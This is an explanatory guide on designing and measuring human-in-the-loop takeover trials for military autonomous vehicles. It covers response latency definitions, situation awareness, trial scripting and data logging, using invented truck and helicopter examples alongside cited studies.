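# Measuring handoff quality in human-in-the-loop trials of military autonomy

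## What a control handoff is and what a trial must establish

A control handoff passes control of a vehicle or task between an autonomous system and a human, in either direction. When the human receives control, the handoff is called a takeover. Uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles can steer themselves for much of a mission, but their designers rely on a person to step in when the vehicle encounters something it cannot handle. That person may respond late, misread the situation, handle the controls badly, or not realise who is in charge. In a human-in-the-loop trial, researchers put real operators at the controls of the vehicle or a simulator, trigger takeovers on purpose, and measure how they go.

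### One takeover, second by second

In an invented trial, with made-up numbers throughout, an operator at a remote station supervises an uncrewed resupply truck as it drives itself along a dirt track at 8 metres per second. Rain has washed out the track ahead, and the truck's software can't find a way around the gap. When the truck is 112 metres from the gap, the software sends a takeover request, which is a signal for the operator to take control. The truck needs 16 metres to stop, which leaves 96 metres, or 12 seconds at its present speed. Those 12 seconds are the time budget, the time between the request and the moment by which the operator must be in effective control.

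| Time from request | Event in the invented takeover | Measure that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 s | Trigger: the sensors detect the washed-out track | None for the operator; the system log records it |
| 0 s | Takeover request: a tone and a line of text | Response latency starts |
| 1.1 s | Attention shift: the operator looks up from a message screen | Response latency |
| 2.3 s | First contact: the operator presses the takeover button | Response latency |
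| 4.0 s | First deliberate input: the operator brakes | Response latency ends, control-input quality starts |
| 9.5 s | Stable control: the truck holds a steady line along the verge | Control-input quality |
| 26 s | Recovered awareness: the operator answers questions about the surroundings as accurately as before | Situation awareness |

Errors can happen at any point on this timeline. The operator may miss the tone, press the wrong button, or steer towards the wrong verge. If the operator has not gained effective control by 12 seconds, the takeover is a failed transfer.

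Measuring response latency requires choosing which response stops the clock, even though it looks like the simplest of the four measures. In the invented case, the latency could be 1.1, 2.3 or 4.0 seconds, depending on that choice. Researchers who study automated cars have the same problem. The standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as running from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop the clock at motor readiness, such as when the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal past 10% of its travel.

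The choice of when to stop timing a handoff matters. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time to motor readiness hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. A trial that stops timing at the button press could therefore rate two operator stations as equal even if people at one of them look at the screen for three seconds longer before doing anything useful.

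(Most of the timing evidence here comes from cars. A car driver sits in the vehicle, while a remote operator sees through cameras and a radio link, so the car figures are a guide to the order and rough scale of events and should not set expectations for a military control station.)

### A fast takeover can be a bad one

Faster takeovers can be worse ones. In their review, Liang and colleagues report that tight time budgets tend to produce short takeover times and poor driving, because drivers overreact. Longer budgets give slower, steadier takeovers, but beyond a certain point safety stops improving much, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. So a system that warns its operators late may record shorter takeover times than one that warns them in good time, simply because the late warning frightens them more.

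A person may respond quickly when taking over control but then do nothing more. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* reports that earlier researchers saw some drivers press the brake and then prove unable to do anything else to avoid a collision. Those drivers did fine if judged only on response time.

Awareness and control quality can also diverge, though the evidence for this is weaker. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) had 57 drivers each perform nine takeovers in a simulator. Each takeover request came seven seconds before the car would have hit an accident ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that the drivers did while the car drove itself, and trained statistical models to predict aspects of each takeover. Higher situation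 awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Takeover quality depended more on "spare capacity", the difference between a driver's capability and the task's demands.

That result deserves some caution because the awareness scores came from drivers' own ratings and eye movements, and nobody checked what the drivers knew against the true state of the road. Drivers also rated their own capability and some aspects of their takeover quality, so part of the link may come from people who rate themselves highly on everything. The finding that response speed and driving quality have different predictors is still reason enough to measure both.

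The team dropped 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switches modes. That is reasonable in a study of driving quality, but those 16 would be some of the most interesting data in a military handoff trial, since a driver who forgets the button may be turning a wheel that has no effect.

### Coming back into the loop

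An operator who takes over after supervising is at a disadvantage to one who has been driving all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. A supervisor takes in information more passively than a driver and gets different feedback. Vigilance also drops when nothing happens, and reliance on the automation turns into complacency. Heavy reliance on automation can also degrade pilots' manual skills through lack of practice, according to *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army study by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025). Better autonomy can make this worse, because it makes takeovers rarer.

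A trial can easily miss the effects of boredom if its operators are still fresh at each handoff. In the 57-driver study, the car drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request. The memory task occupied the drivers' attention, but a minute is too short for anyone to get bored the way a supervisor does in the fourth hour of a shift.

What the out-of-the-loop operator mainly lacks is situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels:

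- **Perception** is noticing what is there. The operator of the invented truck sees that a second truck is following.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what it means. The second truck is getting closer, because it has not slowed down.
- **Projection** is anticipating what comes next. If the first truck stops here, the second will reach it in a few seconds.

These levels return at different times. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched road videos of different lengths and then tried to reproduce the traffic layout. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout well, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. The participants were building a picture from scratch rather than recovering from a handoff, so the exact figures may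 not transfer.

Drivers seem to take control with only a partial picture of the traffic and fill in the rest while driving. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* describes a more orderly sequence, in which the driver perceives the warning, processes it, gains situation awareness, decides, and gets hands and feet into position, all before acting. But a survey of 520 takeover cases, cited in a review by Liang and colleagues, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, which is too short to rebuild a full picture of the traffic.

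This is why the invented timeline puts recovered awareness last, well after the time budget has run out. At 9.5 seconds the truck is under stable control, and latency and control-input quality look good. But if the operator reverses at 15 seconds to get a better angle on the verge, the truck may back into the one behind it.

How control passes also affects what the operator knows. Vogl and colleagues distinguish voluntary handoffs, which the operator starts or confirms, from forced handoffs, which the system makes on its own. A voluntary handoff lets the operator anticipate and prepare for the change, but adds a decision at a busy moment. A forced handoff removes that decision and can serve as a backup when the operator is slow or incapacitated, but it may leave the operator disoriented. In their experiment, automation mostly took or offered to take subtasks from a pilot, so their definitions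 apply more reliably than their results to cases where the operator takes control from automation.

In many takeovers, the operator confirms the handoff but outside events set the deadline. The operator of the hypothetical truck confirms by pressing a button, and has to do so before the truck reaches the washed-out track. The designers have to decide what happens if nobody presses it. If control passes to the operator anyway, the truck may roll on with nobody steering. If control stays with the software, the truck carries on under a planner that has no route. The obvious solution for a truck is to stop automatically, but an aeroplane can't stop in flight.

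### Failures between the autonomy and the interface

The autonomy and the operator's interface can each pass tests against their own specifications, and takeovers can still fail in the fielded system. The weak point is control authority, meaning whose commands the system will act on at a given moment. The human and the software may both be sending steering commands, or the human may be waiting for the software to act after it has already stopped controlling the system.

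The US Air Force met this problem with the XQ-58A, a jet-powered uncrewed aircraft that machine-learning agents first flew in July 2023. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, explain that separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before anyone integrated them. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was not always in control in that mode, because it also had to request control from the flight computer and receive consent. The pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing.

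Bowers and Thomas used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts map every controller, human or software, along with the commands and feedback that pass between them. The analysts ask which commands would be dangerous if given wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all, and what could lead a controller to make that mistake. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, which appears in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, Bowers and Thomas report that the original handoff design created scenarios in which confusion over whether the pilot or the autonomy had control could be catastrophic. A scripted manoeuvre for passing control safely to the human introduced new risks.

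The team did this analysis after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments. It still found 50 more safety-critical issues and led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). But STPA does not estimate how often a confused pilot would do the wrong thing, which requires putting pilots in the situation and counting their errors.

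Confusion about which station had control contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S McCain*. The handoff was between two crew stations and involved no autonomy, but the mechanism is the same. While transferring control of the propellers, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering as well, and the helmsman thought the ship had lost its steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that steering was available the whole time. The crew was running the system in a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

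According to the Naval Safety Command, several more transfers followed in the confusion, and the destroyer hit a tanker five minutes after the captain ordered speed control moved. Ten sailors died. Neither the steering nor the propulsion failed mechanically, so a test of the steering gear alone would have found nothing wrong.

### What US test policy asks for

Operational testing evaluates whether a system is effective and suitable for the forces that will use it. The main document on autonomy for this kind of testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Under paragraph 3.3.a(3), testers must evaluate human-machine integration, including how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, even when it leaves its expected performance envelope. They must also evaluate users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, which is close to a description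 of a takeover. Elsewhere, the manual requires testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the human-machine team, and each programme's test strategy to cover human-machine teaming.

The paragraph sets no limit on how long a user may take to react and no level of awareness that a user must reach. The only response time it mentions is the machine's, in responding to the user. In July 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, still listed the manual in *DoW Manuals & Publications* with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no changes. The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the XQ-58A's agents, until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover the aircraft that best illustrates the handoff problem.

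The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, the earlier stage in which engineers are still changing the system. It is advisory, and in it the Department of Defense acknowledges that models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are "not yet comprehensive or mature". Section 4.2.8 gives two warnings that apply directly to handoffs: surveys of user opinion are not enough, and neither reaction time nor accuracy may capture how people perform in a complex setting. Section 5.4.3 recommends testable requirements for who holds authority and how handoffs work, and separate measures of perception, comprehension and projection. For systems that a human supervises, it advises testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds effectively.

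This is sensible, but it leaves the hard choices to the programme. A universal pass mark would probably be a mistake, because a twelve-second handoff may be quick enough for a truck on a dirt track but far too slow for an aircraft close to the ground. The programme has to set the limit for the specific mission and vehicle, and record it before the trial starts.

### Three questions a trial can answer

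The designer has to know what the trial is for before scripting any takeovers, because a "good" handoff can mean at least three things.

**Is design A better than design B?** Suppose the invented truck has two candidate operator stations, one of which shows in large letters who has control. The cleanest way to compare them is to have the same operators use both. The simulator does not have to be perfect, because many of its flaws will affect both stations alike. In the Army study, Vogl and colleagues used this approach with 24 aviators, who each worked through all four combinations of two display styles and two handoff methods on a simplified flight simulation. A trial like this can show which combination is best, but not whether it is good enough to fly.

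**Does the system meet a threshold?** The requirement might be that operators gain effective control within 12 seconds in at least 95% of takeovers. The realism of the simulator and the choice of operators matter a great deal here, because the result is a claim about performance in the field. An average can hide failures. In their review, Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning that a minority of people take much longer than the rest. Nine takeovers of 5 seconds and one of 15 average 6 seconds, even though the 15-second takeover fails the requirement. Showing that a system meets such a threshold can require a large number of takeovers.

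**How does it fail?** The designer scripts difficult cases, such as takeovers at the worst moment or alerts that contradict each other. The guidebook describes a version of this called failure path testing, in which testers trace and provoke the sequences of events that lead to an error. Its examples are mostly software faults, but one, the race condition, fits handoffs well. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two events happens first, as when an operator presses the takeover button just as the autonomy disengages. STPA is a good source of such scripts.

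Results from a trial built for one question can be misleading when used to answer another. If a third of takeovers fail in scripts written to cause failures, that fraction is almost no guide to the failure rate in service. If engineers fix the display halfway through a threshold trial, the runs before and after the fix come from two different systems. One trial can still serve more than one purpose if it keeps the runs separate, for instance with a fixed block of representative takeovers first and the ones designed to cause failures afterwards. That order also prevents the harder ones from making operators more alert during the runs that count towards the threshold.

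## Scripting the transfers

The script of a handoff trial specifies what goes wrong in each takeover, what the operator is doing at the time and what the operator must do next. The worked example from here on is an invented trial of an optionally crewed helicopter, which can fly with or without a pilot on board. In the trial, it flies itself while a pilot supervises from a ground station.

### From the trigger to the next task

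A takeover starts with a trigger, such as a sensor failing or the helicopter reaching the edge of the area where the autonomy is allowed to fly. The simplest method is to have an experimenter switch the autonomy off from a control desk, which makes the moment exact and repeatable. But this removes the warning signs that can precede a real failure. When a real terrain sensor degrades, the helicopter may slow down or wander first, and an attentive pilot would notice. Feeding bad sensor data to the software keeps those signs, but sometimes the software handles the bad data and there is no takeover to measure.

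The script must then specify whether the operator gets a takeover request. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a guide to designing takeover experiments for cars, separates transitions that the system requests from those that the driver must start because the system has failed silently. A silent failure tests whether the operator is monitoring at all, while a requested takeover mostly tests the alert and what the operator does after it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter takeover times when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual or absent. A trial should report requested and silent takeovers separately, because an average over both depends heavily on the proportion of each.

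Car researchers often use a time budget of 7 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, but the budgets recommended in individual studies range from 5 to 15 seconds. The studies used different drivers, scenarios and standards for a good enough budget. Some standards were based on safety and others on what drivers preferred.

A time budget worked out from the vehicle is better. Chappelow and Smith (1999), in *Pilot Intervention Times in Helicopter Emergencies*, show one way to start. They cut all engine power in three helicopter simulators, left the controls alone and noted when the situation became unrecoverable. That took 3.8 seconds in a Chinook, 5.4 in a Super Puma and 10 in an S61N. As with the truck's stopping distance, the budget has to leave time for the recovery itself.

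The operator's task before a failure can matter as much as the failure itself. In the S61N simulator, 16 pilots twice faced an autopilot fault that pitched the nose up, first in the hover and later in the cruise. They began to correct it after an average of 0.40 seconds in the hover, where a pilot watches the aircraft's attitude closely, and 1.59 seconds in the cruise. They were slower in the cruise even though the first fault had given them more reason to expect the second.

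Duration is harder to script than activity. A side task occupies the operator's eyes and hands, but it can keep the operator awake. ISO cites a study in which drivers who had a quiz to answer were less drowsy than drivers with nothing to do. The safest choice is to copy the workload of the real job, including the hours when the operator has nothing to do.

The vehicle's state at transfer includes its height, speed and trim, and the position of the operator's stick relative to the autonomy's commands. If the stick is centred while the autonomy holds a steep bank, the helicopter may lurch when control passes. A carelessly chosen starting state can also make a takeover impossible. Two of the 16 hover faults ended in a crash, which Chappelow and Smith attribute to the fault starting too close to the ground.

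The last choice is what the operator must do after the transfer. If the task is only to hold the helicopter level, a pilot who is unaware of the surroundings will score as well as one who is fully aware of them. In the invented trial, a power line is ahead and another aircraft is off to one side, so the pilot has to know about both to choose a safe turn.

### Transfers back, false requests and quiet stretches

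When pilots hand control back to the machine, they may let go of the stick before the autonomy has engaged, or keep steering after it has. A script can include a few handbacks that the flight computer rejects, to test whether pilots notice that they are still flying. The flight computer on the XQ-58A could reject handbacks.

A false request is a takeover request issued when nothing is wrong. Including some in a trial shows whether operators check the situation before taking the controls, and whether they respond more slowly to the next genuine request. The rate matters because if half the requests are false, operators will learn to distrust the system in a way they wouldn't if it were more reliable.

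Stretches with no transfer let evaluators detect fading vigilance and unnecessary takeovers, and they make the trial more like the job. Sibley, Coyne and Sherwood, in *Research Considerations and Tools for Evaluating Human-Automation Interaction with Future Unmanned Systems*, point out that automation is usually meant to reduce how often people have to step in. Most experiments on supervising automated systems nevertheless make people step in frequently, because that gives researchers a clear way to measure performance. The results then apply only to a narrow range of missions. A quiet stretch may take up an hour of an operator's time without yielding any takeovers, and quiet stretches are usually the first thing cut when the schedule is tight.

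### Surprise wears off

Operators respond faster, and often better, when they know a handoff is coming. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a motion simulator. (In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.) Before one stall, the experimenters told the pilots it would happen as they passed a landmark. Before the other, the pilots believed that stall practice was over and that an exercise on spatial disorientation had begun. The experimenters also asked for a sickness rating just as the surprise stall started, on a scale placed away from the flight displays. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

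The pilots first responded after 2.02 seconds on average when they expected the stall and after 4.12 seconds when they did not. The recovery procedure gives priority to pushing the nose down. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did this correctly in the expected stall, but only six did in the surprise stall. No pilot met more of the four performance criteria in the surprise stall than in the expected one, although all of them recovered safely.

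The doubled response time is weak evidence about surprise because, as Landman and colleagues warn, looking away at a sickness scale would slow anyone down. The procedural errors are more convincing, because a pilot who has looked back at the displays and started to act still has to do things in the right order.

*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies in which pilots met unexpected events, such as a warning light or an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 48% of first events and 29% of later ones. The miss rate for events outside the window fell from 50% to 23% between first and later events. For events inside the cockpit it stayed at 41%, possibly because pilots half expect instrument trouble from their ordinary flying. The studies differed in many other ways, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that how many more first events pilots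 miss depends on how surprising the events are. A pilot whose whole job is to supervise an autonomous helicopter may be less surprised by a takeover request than an airline pilot is by a stall.

Researchers have seen the same pattern in cars and helicopters. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that drivers took over faster if they had already done so in the same experiment. Chappelow and Smith found that pilots' first and later responses to the same emergency differed significantly, and they left the later ones out of most of their analysis.

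Varying the timing of a transfer makes it only a little harder to anticipate. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator study in which the request to take over came at a random moment, but always within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. The drivers couldn't predict the exact moment, but after a few rounds they must have known it was close. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) varied the hazard, the speed limit and the bend of the road to limit learning, but sent the requests at nearly fixed intervals, so drivers could still learn when to expect one.

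A good cover story may make a second surprise possible. Half of the pilots in the stall study flew the expected stall before the surprise one. The order made no significant difference, although groups that small would reveal only a large effect. Each further deception is less likely to work, so a trial can plan on one surprised takeover per operator, or perhaps two. With 24 pilots, that is about 24 surprised takeovers, too few to rule out a 10% failure rate even if all of them succeed.

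### Training, order and choice of operators

Operators who are still learning the controls make errors unrelated to handoffs, so they should practise until they reach a set standard, however long that takes. Landman and colleagues had each pilot repeat the last practice stall until the recovery was good enough, which took two or three attempts on average and five at most. Even so, half the pilots later responded late to stall warnings or set off new ones in the stall that they knew was coming. The researchers could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would cope with surprise. Requiring several good runs in a row would therefore be a stronger criterion than requiring just one.

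Practice teaches operators what to expect, but holding it on an earlier day and mixing it with other tasks makes the first takeover of the trial less predictable.

The order of conditions matters because operators improve with practice and tire as the day goes on. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* arranges its nine scenarios in a Latin square, a set of orders in which each scenario appears once in every position. An operator's first exposure to an event can't be rotated this way. One remedy is to repeat the event later at a different place and compare each operator's two runs, but the trial cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of practice.

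The operators should resemble the people who will do the job. In Chappelow and Smith's study, RAF pilots in the Chinook simulator took 1.07 seconds on average to start responding to a total power failure, compared with 1.67 and 2.22 seconds for civil pilots in the other two simulators. Chappelow and Smith suggest that military training may explain part of the difference, but the helicopters differed too.

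A trial of whether a system meets a threshold needs the full range of people who will use it. Choosing similar operators makes effects easier to detect, so it was sensible for Landman and colleagues to exclude simulator instructors and anyone with air force, aerobatic or gliding experience from an experiment on surprise. A threshold trial also needs some operators with many hours on the system. ISO warns that long experience with few disengagements can lead to over-trust and worse takeovers, while a newcomer has had no time to become complacent.

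### Simulators, aircraft and safety pilots

A desktop simulation lets the designer script almost any failure, pause at any moment and repeat the same takeover with many operators. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues) presents STAR-SKY, a simulation testbed for experiments on shifting tasks between people and autonomy. Desktop set-ups suit comparisons of alerts and displays, but scores for control inputs made with a cheap joystick are unlikely to carry over to the real station.

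A full simulator still allows crashes and adds realistic controls, displays and sometimes motion, but it can lack important cues. Chappelow and Smith measured no significant linear acceleration on the simulators' flight decks as a power failure began, so their pilots probably relied on changes in engine and rotor noise.

The defence term for mixed testing is live, virtual and constructive. Live means real equipment, virtual means people working in simulators, and constructive means computer-generated. For example, a real helicopter could fly over an empty range while its pilot sees simulated traffic on the display. The Department of Defense's guidebook advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding the other parts as the system matures. It also recommends surrogate aircraft, which range from foam hobby models to the X-62A, a complex fighter surrogate. Testers can use a surrogate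 to check whether the handoff logic works, but not to predict how well a pilot will handle the real helicopter unless the two fly alike.

Live trials include the real radio link, weather and vehicle, but testers can't safely stage most dangerous failures or pause a helicopter in flight to question the pilot. It is hard to say in general how far simulator results differ from live ones. Liang and colleagues compare 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, with the 2.72-second average from the research literature, and take the gap as a warning about simulators, but the drivers and situations probably differed too. Simulators can also bias alertness in either direction. Chappelow and Smith suspect that pilots are more alert in a simulator session, while ISO reports that drivers get drowsy faster in simulators than on the road. Running a few of the same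 takeovers both live and in simulation, with the same operators, is more informative than applying a correction from someone else's study.

A live trial usually needs a safety pilot, who can take control from the operator if things go wrong. In an optionally crewed helicopter, the safety pilot can sit in the cockpit. Suppose the time budget is 8 seconds, and the safety pilot steps in 6 seconds after the request because the operator has done nothing. The operator might have responded at 7 seconds or never, so the evaluators know only that the latency was longer than 6 seconds.

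Safety pilots step in on the slowest and worst takeovers, so deleting those runs would make the system look better than it is. Chappelow and Smith had a similar problem when they discarded responses whose end they could not identify. They thought this had probably removed long responses more often than short ones and made their estimates of slow performance slightly too low. Counting every intervention as a failed transfer would make the system look worse than it is, because a cautious safety pilot will sometimes interrupt an operator who was about to succeed.

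The safety pilot therefore needs a written limit for intervening, such as a minimum height, and the log must include the time and reason for every intervention. Engineers can load the helicopter's state at that moment into a simulator to find out how much time was left, but this won't show what the operator would have done in that time. A safety pilot may also affect takeovers without touching the controls, because operators who know that someone will catch their mistakes may be calmer, or less careful, than they would be alone.

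### One clock for the log

In a hypothetical takeover, the pilot presses the takeover button 2.4 seconds after the request. The ground station's display changes to "pilot" immediately, and the pilot moves the stick at 2.6 seconds. But the button message takes 0.5 seconds to reach the helicopter, and the flight computer needs another 0.6 seconds to disengage the autonomy, so the stick has no effect until 3.5 seconds. The pilot sees no response, pushes harder and overshoots. An evaluator with only a log of the flight path would blame the pilot for the overshoot, but the cause was the display changing before the pilot had control.

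To tell such cases apart, the trial has to record both sides of the handoff:

| Channel | What to record | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| System mode | Whose commands the flight computer is acting on | Real control authority from assumed authority |
| Displayed mode | What the station shows, and when the screen changes | A confused pilot from a misleading display |
| Raw control inputs | Every stick, pedal and button movement, including those without effect | A pilot who did nothing from one whose inputs did nothing |
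| Link delay | Travel time in each direction, throughout the flight | A slow pilot from a slow link |
| Gaze | Where the operator is looking | A mode change that the pilot misread from one the pilot never saw |
| Voice | Speech and alert sounds | Hesitation from silence |
| Stated belief | Who the operator thinks has control | A deliberate choice from a mistake about authority |

Stated belief is awkward to measure because asking "Who has control?" in the middle of a takeover prompts the pilot to check. ISO notes that awareness of the operating mode is difficult to measure when the mode keeps changing, and that questions after the drive capture only part of it. A spoken callout at every transfer, such as "I have control", gives a time-stamped record of belief without an extra question. But if crews will not make that callout in service, adding it to the trial may prevent some of the confusion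 the trial is meant to detect.

All these channels need the same clock. In the Super Puma simulator, Chappelow and Smith noticed that some response times were too short to be real. They found that recording began 0.33 seconds after the failure on average, and added that amount to every time. For one of the failures, the corrected mean time to start a response was only 0.90 seconds, more than a third of which was the lag. The clocks in separate devices also drift apart. An eye tracker whose clock runs 50 parts per million fast gains 0.18 seconds an hour, or about half a second in a three-hour session. A shared time signal prevents this. If a device can't accept one, a flash and a tone that every recorder picks up at the start and end of each run will reveal the drift.

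### The invented helicopter trial

The invented trial uses a full simulator of the ground station because the trial's script includes freezes and possible crashes. Twenty-four pilots each perform 12 takeovers, 288 in all. The time budget is always 8 seconds, which is 320 metres of flight at 40 metres per second.

| Type of takeover | Per pilot | All pilots | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, unannounced, uninterrupted | 1 | 24 | Response to surprise, control-input scoring |
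| Later, uninterrupted | 6 | 144 | Control-input scoring |
| Later, with a freeze | 5 | 120 | Awareness questions |
| Total | 12 | 288 | |

The pilots train on an earlier day until they complete three clean takeovers in a row. In the briefing on the day of the trial, the experimenters lead them to believe that the takeover exercises will start after a break. The first takeover comes before the break, 40 minutes into a quiet flight. The takeover request sounds as usual, but the takeover counts as unannounced because the pilot has no reason to expect a request then. The pilots agree beforehand that the briefing may leave things out, and the experimenters explain afterwards what it omitted.

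The other 11 takeovers follow at irregular gaps of 5 to 25 minutes, averaging 12, so the flying takes a little under three hours. One of the uninterrupted takeovers repeats the first takeover's event in a different place. After each uninterrupted takeover, the pilot hands control back to the autonomy.

In the other five takeovers, the simulator freezes and the displays go blank so that the pilot can answer questions about the situation. The freeze comes 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 seconds after the pilot takes control, and each pilot gets each delay once. Five orders from a Latin square spread the delays across the session. With 24 pilots, four of the orders go to five pilots each and the fifth goes to four. The pilots don't know which takeovers will include a freeze.

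A freeze cuts off whatever the pilot would have done next, so the control-input scores come from the 168 uninterrupted takeovers. The response latency scores can include all 288 takeovers because no freeze starts until the pilot has taken control. Silent failures and false requests come in a separate block after the twelfth takeover and do not count towards the 288.

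## Measuring response latency

Response latency is the time from the takeover request, or from the triggering event if there is no request, to a defined operator response. The start and end points can each be chosen in several ways. In the hypothetical helicopter takeover with the misleading display, the pilot pressed the button at 2.4 seconds and the stick took effect at 3.5 seconds. Suppose also that the terrain sensor began to fail 1.5 seconds before the helicopter sent the request, and that the request took 0.6 seconds to appear on the pilot's screen. All the latencies below are in seconds and describe this takeover.

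| End point | From the event | From sending the request | From displaying the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot looks at the takeover message | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Hand touches the stick | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Pilot presses the button | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| First deliberate stick input | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Autonomy disengages | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The longest is seven times the shortest, so a latency reported without its start and end points is close to useless.

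### Starting the clock

A clock that starts at the event includes the time the machine takes to detect the problem, which can be most of the total. Eurocopter's *Helicopter failure correction times* (2003) describes a simulator test in which one engine slowly lost power during a night approach. The engine computers took 15 seconds to detect the failure, and the warning came half a second later. None of the seven pilots noticed anything before the warning. If a pilot reacted 2 seconds after it, the latency would be 2 seconds timed from the warning, which is fair to the pilot, or 17.5 seconds timed from the start of the failure, which is how long the helicopter flew with a fault that nobody was dealing with.

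Starting the clock at the alert can also hide an improvement. The CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, published an assessment of a filter that typically warned helicopter pilots of a failure 0.5 to 1.4 seconds sooner. Pilots who reacted equally fast to the earlier warning would respond sooner after the failure, but their latency measured from the warning would not change.

Operators sometimes respond to a cue that comes before the official start. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* leaves out studies in which the hazard and the request came at different moments, because nobody could tell which one the drivers were answering. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) has a similar difficulty. One group's system released a smell 3 seconds before the warning tone, but the clock started at the tone. That group averaged 2.12 seconds,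 against 3.78 for drivers who had only the tone. Any driver who noticed the smell had 3 extra seconds that the clock missed. (Few drivers recalled noticing it and the group had six members, so the difference may just be chance.)

### Choosing a response and a threshold

Gaze is the earliest response a trial can record, but an operator can look at a message without taking it in. A hand on the stick shows little more than readiness. Disengagement matters because it determines who has control, but its timing depends partly on the software.

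In a car, the driver's first input and the disengagement of driver assistance nearly coincide. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from ordinary driving with driver assistance. When the driver braked or steered, the input began before the assistance disengaged in 65.6% of cases, often because the input itself switched the assistance off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The gap can be much longer over a radio link, so a trial of a remote station should log both times.

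For most purposes the best end point is the first deliberate input, which has to be separated from incidental movements by a threshold. The threshold used in driving studies, 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake travel, comes from *“Take over!”* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), who reasoned that smaller steering movements only steady the car and that lighter braking barely slows it. Other researchers count any input or use steering acceleration. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) reports two latencies for each takeover, one to the first movement of the wheel or brake and one to a 2-degree change in steering angle.

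Two degrees means nothing on a helicopter stick, but the reasoning behind it still applies:

1. Record the stick while pilots rest a hand on it and while they hold the helicopter steady. In the invented trial, 99% of these movements stay within 4% of full travel.
2. Set the threshold a little higher and require the movement to last. The trial uses 5% of travel for at least 0.1 seconds, measured from where the stick was at the transfer.
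3. Ask pilots to turn at a tone, and check that the threshold catches every turn without much lag.
4. Check that an input of that size visibly changes the flight path.

The designer should do this before the trial, because a threshold chosen afterwards can be the one that makes the preferred station look faster.

A throttle needs a different rule because it stays where the operator leaves it. Moving it to match the power the autonomy was already using is preparation, so the threshold should be a change in power large enough to alter speed or height. This end point cannot be used when the right response is to leave every control alone. The invented trial avoids that problem by putting a power line ahead, so every pilot has to turn.

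Many drone operators have no stick, so their equivalent of a deliberate input is sending a command from a screen. A NASA (2016) timeline for pilots avoiding other aircraft marks when the pilot notifies air traffic control, starts editing the route, uploads a first version and uploads the final one. Recording the start of the edit as well as the upload distinguishes a pilot who was slow to decide from one who decided quickly but then had trouble with a menu.

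### Link and display delay

The pilot's latency should exclude delays the pilot could not control. In the table, it is the 2.3 seconds from seeing the request to moving the stick. The system's latency should include every delay, because the helicopter keeps approaching the terrain even while a signal is crossing the radio link. Here it is 3.5 seconds, the time the helicopter flew before the pilot's stick had any effect.

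The pilot gets only part of the 8-second time budget in the invented trial. The request takes 0.6 seconds to appear, the button message takes 0.5 seconds to travel back and the autonomy takes 0.6 seconds to disengage. The pilot therefore has 6.3 seconds to press the button after seeing the request, and using all of it leaves no time to recover the flight path.

Testers should measure the delay in each direction separately, since halving the round-trip time may give the wrong figure for both. *Remote Teleoperation of Endovascular Robots* (2026) reports median one-way delays of up to 392 milliseconds for commands and 523 for video, in tests of robots controlled over a network to steer a wire through blood vessels.

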